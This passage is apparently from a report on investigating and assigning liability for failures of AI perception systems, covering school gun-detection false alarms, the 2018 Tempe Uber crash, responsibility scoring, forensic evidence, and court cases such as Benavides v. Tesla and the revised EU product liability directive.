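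Boredom is also a problem. If the cameras also record two real guns a year and the software detects both, there are 350 false alerts for each real one. Five people who share the work equally would each cancel 140 false alerts a year and see a real gun about once every two and a half years. By then they may have stopped looking closely. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images. A district could do the same with staged footage, as long as a test alert can never reach the police.

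Even careful checkers will make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one false alert in 100, they send armed police to a school seven times a year. To keep this to once every two years, they can wrongly confirm no more than one false alert in 1,400. They could achieve that by cancelling every doubtful alert, but if this made them cancel the alert for one real gun in 20, they would dismiss a real gun about once every ten years.

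The risk of a mistaken call to the police also grows with the number of people who receive each alert. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification. If every false alert went to 15 people, the district's 700 alerts would become 10,500 notifications a year. If each recipient had a one in 10,000 chance of acting on an alert after somebody had cancelled it, the police would get about one mistaken call a year, or about one every three years if each alert went to five people.

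This supports the inspector general's recommendation to review the number of recipients. With a shorter list, however, the principal might hear about an alert only after the safety office has confirmed it, and a real warning could arrive two minutes late, which is a long time during a shooting. A reasonable compromise is to tell the principal immediately, so that staff can lock the doors, and have the police check with the safety office before they treat a forwarded alert as current.

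### What an attacker could exploit

The Kenwood alarm was an error, but an attacker could use the same chain of events without knowing anything about machine learning. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state body, defines "swatting" as a false report of an emergency or threat intended to prompt an immediate tactical police response. Such a report usually depends on a convincing story, and a genuine picture from a school's own security system would be more convincing than most stories. A screenshot also wouldn't show that somebody had later canceled the alert.

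Somebody could also provoke a new alert by holding a harmless object as if it were a gun, perhaps when the usual reviewers are away. If somebody provoked 20 false alerts in one day, and reviewers normally see only two, they might cancel the next one without looking properly, even if it showed a real gun. Retraining the model might make these alerts harder to provoke, but it would not help against an old screenshot.

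The customer and the police can deal with the screenshot. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. These proposals come from an opposing party in a lawsuit, but they would address the failure the inspector general described, and the first two don't rely on the principal noticing anything.

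They would also make a false cancellation more dangerous. An intruder who stole a reviewer's password could cancel an alert about a real gun, and the dispatcher would have a good reason not to send anyone. The district should therefore require two reviewers, using separate accounts, to cancel an alert, and dispatchers should still send officers if a witness independently reports a gun.

The Maryland Center for School Safety advises schools to test their notification procedures regularly and to take part in exercises with the police. One exercise could begin with a cancelled alert that somebody forwards to a dispatcher, to see whether the dispatcher checks it. Another could begin with a real alert that a reviewer has wrongly cancelled, to see how long it takes anyone to notice.

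## Tracing a failure back to those who contributed

An exercise can reveal that a dispatcher never checked whether somebody had cancelled an alert, but not whether the dispatcher was careless, had too much to do, or had no access to the alert system. To find out, investigators need to know who was supposed to do what, which is much easier to write down before a failure than to reconstruct afterwards.

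### Mapping tasks and questioning them

Ryan and colleagues propose that a team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the workplace draw a diagram. The team lists the actors, which can be people, organisations or AI systems, then their tasks and the resources they produce or use, such as a warning or a set of training images. It starts with what happens when the system is running and works back to how the system was developed.

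Lines connect these items. Each line from an actor to a task is labelled with one of the four senses of responsibility. Other lines show that an actor uses a resource, answers to another actor or acts in that actor's place. Before a failure, nearly every label refers to role responsibility, such as a task or a legal duty. After a failure, the team adds causal, moral and legal labels where the evidence supports them.

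In the paper's simplest example, a driving system watches for pedestrians and warns a safety driver, who relies on the warning to intervene. If the warning is late, the driver will probably be late too. After a crash, the system gets only a causal label, because a machine can't be liable or deserve blame. The driver may get a moral or legal label, even though the delay began with the system.

The team then questions each task with seven guidewords, which Ryan and colleagues adapted from earlier methods for finding hazards in industrial processes.

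| Guideword | Problem | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Somebody does only part of the task | The testers try only people who are standing up |
| Misassigned | The wrong party has the task | The small firm has to set a threshold that only the truck maker can change |
| Overloaded | One party has too much to do | A supervisor watches for truck alarms while running the loading dock |
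| Duplicated or conflicting | Two parties do the same task or work against each other | The truck maker and the warehouse both install updates, on different schedules |
| Missing | Nobody does the task | Nobody checks that the trucks still run at the approved threshold |
| Early or late | The task happens at the wrong time | The test report arrives after the update is installed |
| Incorrect | Somebody does the task wrongly | Labellers mark people in orange vests as shelving |

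When the team finds a problem with a task, it follows the lines to see who depends on that task, then adds or reassigns work. In the warehouse, the lines would run from the threshold to the trucks and then to the workers. The remedy would be the one already in the warehouse's extended table, where the testers approve every change.

The team should question each remedy in the same way. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a program they are developing, which predicts complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. No accident had occurred, but they found that somebody needed to check the software tools behind the program, because a bug could affect a patient's treatment unnoticed. But several of their remedies for wrong predictions relied on the doctor to notice the mistake. This could overload the doctor, who might carry more risk with the program than without it.

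There is no good evidence yet that these diagrams prevent accidents. Ryan and colleagues say they could check the diabetes diagram against a real accident if one happened, but it would be unethical to cause one. They also have no strict criteria for moral labels, so two careful teams could label the same task differently.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The table below condenses the timeline in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

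| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
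| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the driver, plan to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked across the road, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after consistently tracking them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had encountered people crossing mid-block, so the company could have anticipated the problem.

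Braking was a separate weakness. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and the system didn't warn the driver during that second. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit on braking build-up fourfold.

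The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working out a priority rule with Volvo.

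The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they had caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's videos. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the crash.

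All seven guidewords apply to this account. Ryan and colleagues mark some of them on their diagram, including the late warning and the insufficient risk analysis, and others come from the NTSB's findings. The classification was incorrect. The two braking systems conflicted, so Uber switched one off. The remaining driver had to record unusual events on a tablet while watching the road, which could overload them, though the tablet played no part in this crash. The head of operations was also the safety manager, which was arguably a misassignment because the same person was responsible for both running the tests and questioning them. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began, so that task was missing.

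### What the courts tested

Ryan and colleagues list eight findings about the crash and judge that seven describe a cause. The eighth concerns the emergency response, which the NTSB considered timely. Four findings concern Uber: its limited monitoring of drivers, its inadequate risk analysis, the disabled braking and its poor safety culture. No court tested these four findings. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability.

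BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour after the probation.

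The driver deserved some of the blame. Watching television at the wheel is a clear breach of a safety driver's role, and the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. But the legal record contains one admission of guilt and nothing on the four findings about Uber, so it is a poor guide to who contributed, which is a good reason to keep the causal and legal labels separate.

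Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and may not have acted voluntarily. The second label is debatable. The pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, whose managers could have relieved some of it.

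The diagram also leaves out Herzberg because she had no task in the system. Ryan and colleagues leave including such people to future work. The same rule would leave the four students out of a diagram of the Kenwood alarm. A team that uses the method should add everyone the system can hurt, even if no line leads from them to a task.

### Scoring how critical each contribution was

A diagram of causes gives no indication of how close the outcome came to depending on any one of them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure of this. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

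$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action. An action that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people must switch before one vote matters, so each supporter scores 1/6.

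Suppose three safeguards fail in the warehouse. The small firm's detector misses a worker, the truck maker's second sensor doesn't stop the truck, and the warehouse supervisor doesn't press the emergency button. The scores depend on how many of these safeguards had to work to prevent the injury.

| Safeguards needed to prevent the injury | Other changes needed ($k$) | Score for each party | Total |
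|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

If any one safeguard would have been enough to prevent the injury, each party scores 1 because it could have prevented the injury alone. If two were needed, each scores 1/2 because its failure would have made a difference only if one of the other safeguards had worked.

The total varies because an investigator works out each party's score separately, by imagining a change in that party's conduct. One party's score of 1 doesn't lower another's. A jury that divides fault into percentages has to make them add up to 100, so it can't simply copy the scores.

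In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision, so the driver's distraction scores about 1. Volvo's braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations, so Uber's decision to leave it off scores about 0.85 if the variations were equally likely. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which included several changes, and the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. By that standard, the original software design also scores about 1. The driver's guilty plea doesn't lower either of Uber's scores.

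The measure is also useful before an accident, because a high score for a single person or component is a warning that the system has no backup. Suppose a car has an attentive driver, functioning emergency braking and a second person watching the road, and any one of them could prevent a particular crash. Each scores 1/3 for the safe outcome, because the other two would have to fail before the outcome depended on that one. Uber tested without the second person and with Volvo's braking off. In an emergency that Uber's own system wouldn't brake for, avoiding a crash depended on the driver alone, who would have scored 1.

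### Blame and what a party knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a party should have expected before it acted. The party, or somebody judging it, lists the situations that were possible at the time and gives each one a probability:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times\text{responsibility in situation } s$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

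The difference between responsibility and blame matters to a model's author. Suppose the small firm trains its detector without any pictures of people in hooded suits, and a truck later hits a hooded worker in a cold store. If such pictures would have prevented the accident, the firm's responsibility is 1. But when it chose the pictures, it might reasonably have thought there was a 5% chance that any customer would use the trucks in a cold store, and a 20% chance that using them there would lead to such an accident. Its blame is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the truck maker had told the firm about the cold store, the firm's blame would have been 0.2.

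The blame scores are useful mainly for comparing what a party knew with what it might have known. Any unlikely accident produces a small score, so a blame of 0.01 doesn't mean that the firm is 1% to blame.

A firm could exploit this definition by never asking where its model will be used. Chockler and Halpern answer that the right probabilities may be those a party should have had. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high if the danger was well documented and the doctor ought to have measured the patient's blood pressure. If the order form mentioned cold storage and nobody at the small firm read it, investigators should likewise use the higher figure.

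The measure leaves out intentions by design. If the colleague with a grudge sticks a pattern on somebody's vest, and either a plain vest or a better detector would have saved the wearer, the colleague and the small firm both have a responsibility of 1. The measure also leaves out the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and another adds 100, each scores 1 for the collapse, because removing either load would have saved the porch. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than responsibility. Investigators can use the scores to test a claim such as "our mistake made no difference", but not to decide who behaved worst.

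### Evidence to keep

Both the diagram and the scores rely on knowing what happened, and some of the evidence disappears quickly. These are the records that an investigator of a warehouse accident would want:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera and lidar data from before and after the event | Truck maker | Whether there was a pattern, a mirror or a dirty lens |
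| All detections and scores, including those below the threshold | Truck maker | Whether the model missed the worker or the threshold excluded a detection |
| Exact model version | Truck maker and small firm | Which model made the decision |
| Threshold and other settings, with a history of changes | Truck maker | Who changed a setting, and after which test |
| Alerts and cancellations, with the times people opened them | Warehouse | Who knew about a danger, and when |
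| Training pictures, labels and saved intermediate versions of the model | Small firm | Whether the training data had gaps or wrong labels |
| Test reports and warnings | All the parties | What each party knew or should have known |
| The vest, lens or other physical object | Warehouse | Whether the failure can be repeated |

The sample contract for the trucks requires logs of detections, scores, thresholds and software versions, but doesn't mention raw sensor data. Nobody could tell from those logs whether the worker was wearing an unusual vest. Keeping all the video might be too expensive, but each truck could automatically save the 30 seconds before and after any collision, emergency stop or reported near miss.

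*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. In the warehouse, that means copying the truck's memory before anyone restarts it or installs an update. The paper also warns that a supplier may change a model without telling anyone, and that outside investigators have no standard way to prove which version was running. The truck maker could reduce this problem by having each truck log a cryptographic hash of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The small firm would then have to keep a copy of every version it releases.

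The Tempe investigation shows why a single record isn't enough. The driver reported using the work tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data and the phone records contradicted this. The video from the car's forward-facing cameras could also have misled investigators, because Herzberg became visible in it only about two seconds before the impact. When investigators visited the road at night, they could see much better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

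Uber supplied most of the technical data, so the NTSB depended on a company whose conduct it was investigating. It could check some of the data against Volvo's own recorders, which matched Uber's data on the car's movements. But those recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds, and Volvo's collision-avoidance system had recorded nothing because it was switched off. A warehouse contract could sensibly require a second recorder that the truck maker doesn't control.

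Each party's access also limits what it can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators who have the model's internal numbers and training data, those who have only logs and settings, and those who can only observe inputs and outputs. After an accident, the small firm could search its pictures for wrong labels, the truck maker could replay the recording through the truck's software, and the warehouse could do little more than repeat the event with a dummy. None of them could complete the investigation alone, and the small firm would be investigating itself. The contracts should therefore let an independent investigator get evidence from all three.

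*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, recommends searching every stage of a system's life, wherever the suspected crime took place. For example, payment records might reveal who sold a dataset, and a labelling company may still have pictures that the model's author has deleted. It also notes that investigators have no established way to analyse many of the traces they find. They have good methods for reading emails and access logs, but explaining why training produced a particular weakness is much harder.

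### Telling an attack from an error

Investigators can't tell from a fault-free log alone whether an attack caused a failure. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that false lidar objects could cause late braking and needless emergency stops even when the controllers worked as specified. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB's explanation of that crash involves no attacker.

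An attack and ordinary bad conditions can also combine. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an altered stop sign and severe sun glare together kept the perception system from producing reliable or consistent results at the distances where the car needed them. Suppose that a truck's detector would normally give a worker a score of 0.9, but a pattern lowers the score by 0.2 and glare lowers it by another 0.15. The score is then 0.55, which is below the truck maker's threshold of 0.6. If any one of the pattern, the glare or the raised threshold had been absent, the truck would have stopped, so each has a responsibility of 1 and the failure should be classed as both an attack and an error.

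The most useful test available today is probably to repeat the incident carefully. Investigators load the saved model and settings, dress one dummy in the worker's patterned vest and another in a plain one, and send the truck towards each many times in the same light. If the truck detects the plain vest but not the patterned one, the pattern is very likely a cause. This test is easier with a detector than with a chatbot, because a detector usually gives the same output for the same picture, while chatbots often choose their words partly at random.

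Even reproducing the failure can't establish intent, because the worker may have bought a shirt whose print happens to confuse the detector. To show that somebody meant to cause harm, investigators need ordinary evidence, such as a print file on a colleague's computer or security footage of the colleague handling the vest.

Automatic methods are at an earlier stage. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks that blur a self-driving system's camera images with sound, distort them with electromagnetic interference or add ghost objects, and proposes a detector for such attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) investigates whether different attacks on real hardware leave distinct "fingerprints" in a car's control, computing load and responsiveness. It describes the lack of research on how attacks affect a real vehicle's behaviour as a critical gap. Even if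 investigators could use these fingerprints to tell one attack from another, they couldn't tell an attack from an accident unless researchers had also collected the traces of many ordinary failures.

Attacks are rare, which makes this harder. Suppose a forensic program correctly flags 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary failures, and that one failure in 100 is an attack. Among 10,000 failures, it would flag 95 attacks and 495 ordinary failures, so only about 16% of the flagged cases would be attacks. A flag would be a good reason to examine the vest, but not nearly enough evidence to accuse anyone.

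Poisoning is even harder to trace, because the evidence may be months old and belong to another company. If the small firm has kept its labels and intermediate versions of the model, it can find out when the detector stopped detecting orange vests and which pictures had just been used to train it. Hundreds of wrong labels from one account on one afternoon would suggest sabotage, although a labeller who misunderstood the instructions could produce the same pattern. If the firm has deleted these records, investigators may have to report that they can't determine the cause. The repair should then address both sabotage and error, with correct labels for the model and tighter control over who can change them.

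## How courts and liability law divide the cost

When a truck hits someone, courts can often decide under liability law who pays the hospital bills, even if investigators never fully explain the failure. The outcome depends on what the injured person has to prove and on how the law splits the bill among several defendants.

### Negligence, defects and shares of fault

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal bases for compensation. Under negligence, the injured person has to show how much care the defendant owed, that the defendant took less care than that, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, somebody who runs a dangerous activity for their own benefit pays if that danger causes harm, however careful they were. Germany applies this rule to the keepers of cars. Under product liability, the injured person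 has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In the earlier warehouse budget, a second sensor cost 15,000 euros a year and prevented 32,000 euros of expected losses from patterned clothing, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. Retraining cost 60,000 euros and prevented 16,000, so the small firm could decline to do it without being negligent. Juries don't usually see such exact figures, but lawyers on both sides make this kind of argument.

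In most American states, injured workers receive fixed benefits through their employer's insurance and can't sue the employer over an accident. A worker hit by a truck would therefore sue the truck maker, even if the warehouse was mostly at fault. A visiting driver could sue both.

Suppose a visiting driver suffers a loss of $1 million, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the truck maker, 30% on the warehouse and 20% on the small firm, which has gone bankrupt. If the law makes each party pay only its own share (several liability), the driver gets $800,000 and loses the small firm's $200,000. If the law lets the driver collect everything from any of them (joint and several liability), the truck maker might have to pay the full $1 million. It could then try to recover $300,000 from the warehouse, but it would probably have to absorb the small firm's $200,000 itself.

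The firms can rearrange these costs among themselves by contract. For example, the small firm might promise to reimburse the truck maker for any injury its model causes, but this wouldn't limit what the driver can claim.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, with some of Autopilot's functions still running. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

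The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It didn't warn McGee or brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

The perception model had therefore done much of its job, and the dispute was mainly about what Tesla had built around it. According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car lacked three features:

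- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two other claims, one about a manufacturing defect and one about negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025).

Both sides had good evidence. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers use the feature on two-lane county roads. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the feature. But McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, and he would have had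 a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. In its order, the court treated it as undisputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share:

$$0.33\times\$129\text{ million}\approx\$42.6\text{ million}$$

About $23.1 million of this was for Angulo and $19.5 million was for Leon's death. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs couldn't collect his $86.4 million share from Tesla because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own fault.

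The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The percentages of fault didn't reduce this sum, because the jury imposed it on Tesla alone. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owed about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages.

### The arguments on appeal

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made, so Tesla's argument about the braking is a serious one.

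It is weaker on geofencing. The car already applied a lower speed limit when it wasn't on a highway, so it could evidently distinguish highways from other roads, and Tesla's manual specified where drivers should use the steering function. The plaintiffs' difficulty there was causation. Their experts accepted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and one of them, Missy Cummings, conceded that his phone might have distracted him without Autopilot too. Bloom still let the jury decide. She reasoned, Stempel reported, that McGee's admission of unsafe driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

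Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation, filed briefs for Tesla in July. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points to the driver's 67% share and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

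The table shows what Tesla would owe under the main outcomes, in millions of dollars. The appeals court could also reduce the compensation or order a new trial.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's compensation | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
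| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Tesla argues that the court should base the cap on its own $42.6 million share. If the court used the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award. A larger share of the fault for McGee, the driver, would therefore reduce the compensation Tesla owes and might also lower the cap on its punitive damages.

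Tesla also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct close to manslaughter, and Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, the company would still owe compensation, because a product can be defective even if its maker didn't behave outrageously.

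### Who had the crash data

The plaintiffs could show what the car had detected because a forensic expert recovered the data. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla had repeatedly denied having this evidence. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over data that the company had told the plaintiffs didn't exist.

Tesla disputes that there was a cover-up. In a motion filed two months before the sanctions, it pointed out that the court had earlier found no bad faith, and complained that the plaintiffs had used the subject to inflame the jury. The judge had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but Cummings said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury had awarded them because of it. If she is right, that may help Tesla's case for a new trial.

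Small differences in such data can change who pays. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot. McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than 20%, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. Without the cars' records, both drivers might have given the same account.

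### What settlements leave undecided

Most such cases never reach a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one settlement in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in February 2023 that was blocking lanes of a Californian highway at the scene of an earlier accident. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother Caleb. Tesla had also settled a case in June 2026 about a pedestrian killed by a car using its Full Self-Driving software.

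The Mendoza case included a claim that Tesla had defrauded buyers about what Autopilot could do, which the Benavides jury didn't have to decide as a separate claim. In May 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the fraud claim to proceed. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the name misled the driver, whether the software was defective, or how much of the fault was his.

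The settlement terms are confidential, so other victims can't use them to estimate a fair sum, and a supplier can't tell how much of its customer's payment resulted from a faulty component. A company with a weak defence also has a good reason to settle, so the cases that reach a jury may be the ones the company thought it could win. Tesla's 33% share in *Benavides* is therefore not a reliable guide to the usual share for a maker.

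### Separating the possible causes

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* knew which company to sue and could eventually prove what its car had detected. A person hurt by a product whose perception model came from another company may first have to work out what each of several companies contributed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examine this problem through three scenarios, one of which involves a cleaning robot.

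Their analysis assumes that the defendant cooperates fully and hands over its documents, training data and logs. Even then, they expect an expert to have trouble proving the cause, because of four features of some AI systems:

- The model learns which things occur together, not which cause which.
- People can't easily follow how it reaches an answer.
- It may behave unexpectedly in conditions it hasn't met before.
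- It may go on learning after the sale, so the version that failed may no longer exist.

The last feature is rarely a problem for a detector that stays fixed between updates, if somebody has kept the old version. The other three would affect the warehouse trucks. A truck might miss a kneeling worker because of gaps in the training pictures, wrong labels, an error in converting the model for the truck's computer, a high threshold, a dirty lens or glare. These six causes could act alone or together, so there are $2^6-1=63$ possible combinations. The worker would have to pay an expert to rule out the plausible ones, though not to test them all.

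Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the small firm's training pictures caused the accident, a 35% chance that the truck maker's threshold did, and a 25% chance that a dirty lens at the warehouse did. A claim against any one of the three parties for its own mistake would fail, even though one of them is certainly responsible.

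Under product liability law, the worker can sue the truck maker without knowing which part failed. The model and the threshold are both parts of the truck, so if either would count as a defect, there is a 75% chance that the truck was defective. The truck maker can dispute responsibility with the small firm afterwards.

### The revised European directive

The European Union has changed its product liability law to make such claims easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. Those rules would normally cover a truck delivered in November 2026 even if it injured somebody in 2028, although a later update that substantially changed the truck could complicate this. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there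 can't simply enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

The directive covers all movable goods and expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The small firm's detector is a component of the truck, so if a defect in the detector makes the truck defective, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, and the worker can sue either or both. The small firm has a defence if the defect comes from the truck's design or the truck maker's instructions. This defence should protect the small firm when the truck maker raised the threshold.

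A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so a truck that accepts unsigned software updates could be defective before anybody attacks it. A maker is also responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. So the truck maker couldn't defend the higher threshold by saying the truck was safe when it left the factory.

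The directive deals with the burden of proof in two ways. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
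- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

A court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. If *Benavides* had been decided under these European rules, a false statement that the crash data didn't exist could have led the court to presume that the car was defective.

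Under the directive, people but not firms can claim compensation for injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of personal data. The warehouse couldn't claim for broken pallets or lost working time, so it still needs its contract. The directive also lets a truck maker agree not to recover its payments from a very small or small software company. The small firm should ask for that promise when it negotiates its contract, although the injured worker could still sue it directly.

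Negligence claims remain under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make them easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When the cause is an attack

These cases offer only indirect guidance on who is liable when somebody attacks a camera system by sticking a printed pattern on a worker's vest. McGee was careless, and nobody attacked the cameras at Tempe or Kenwood.

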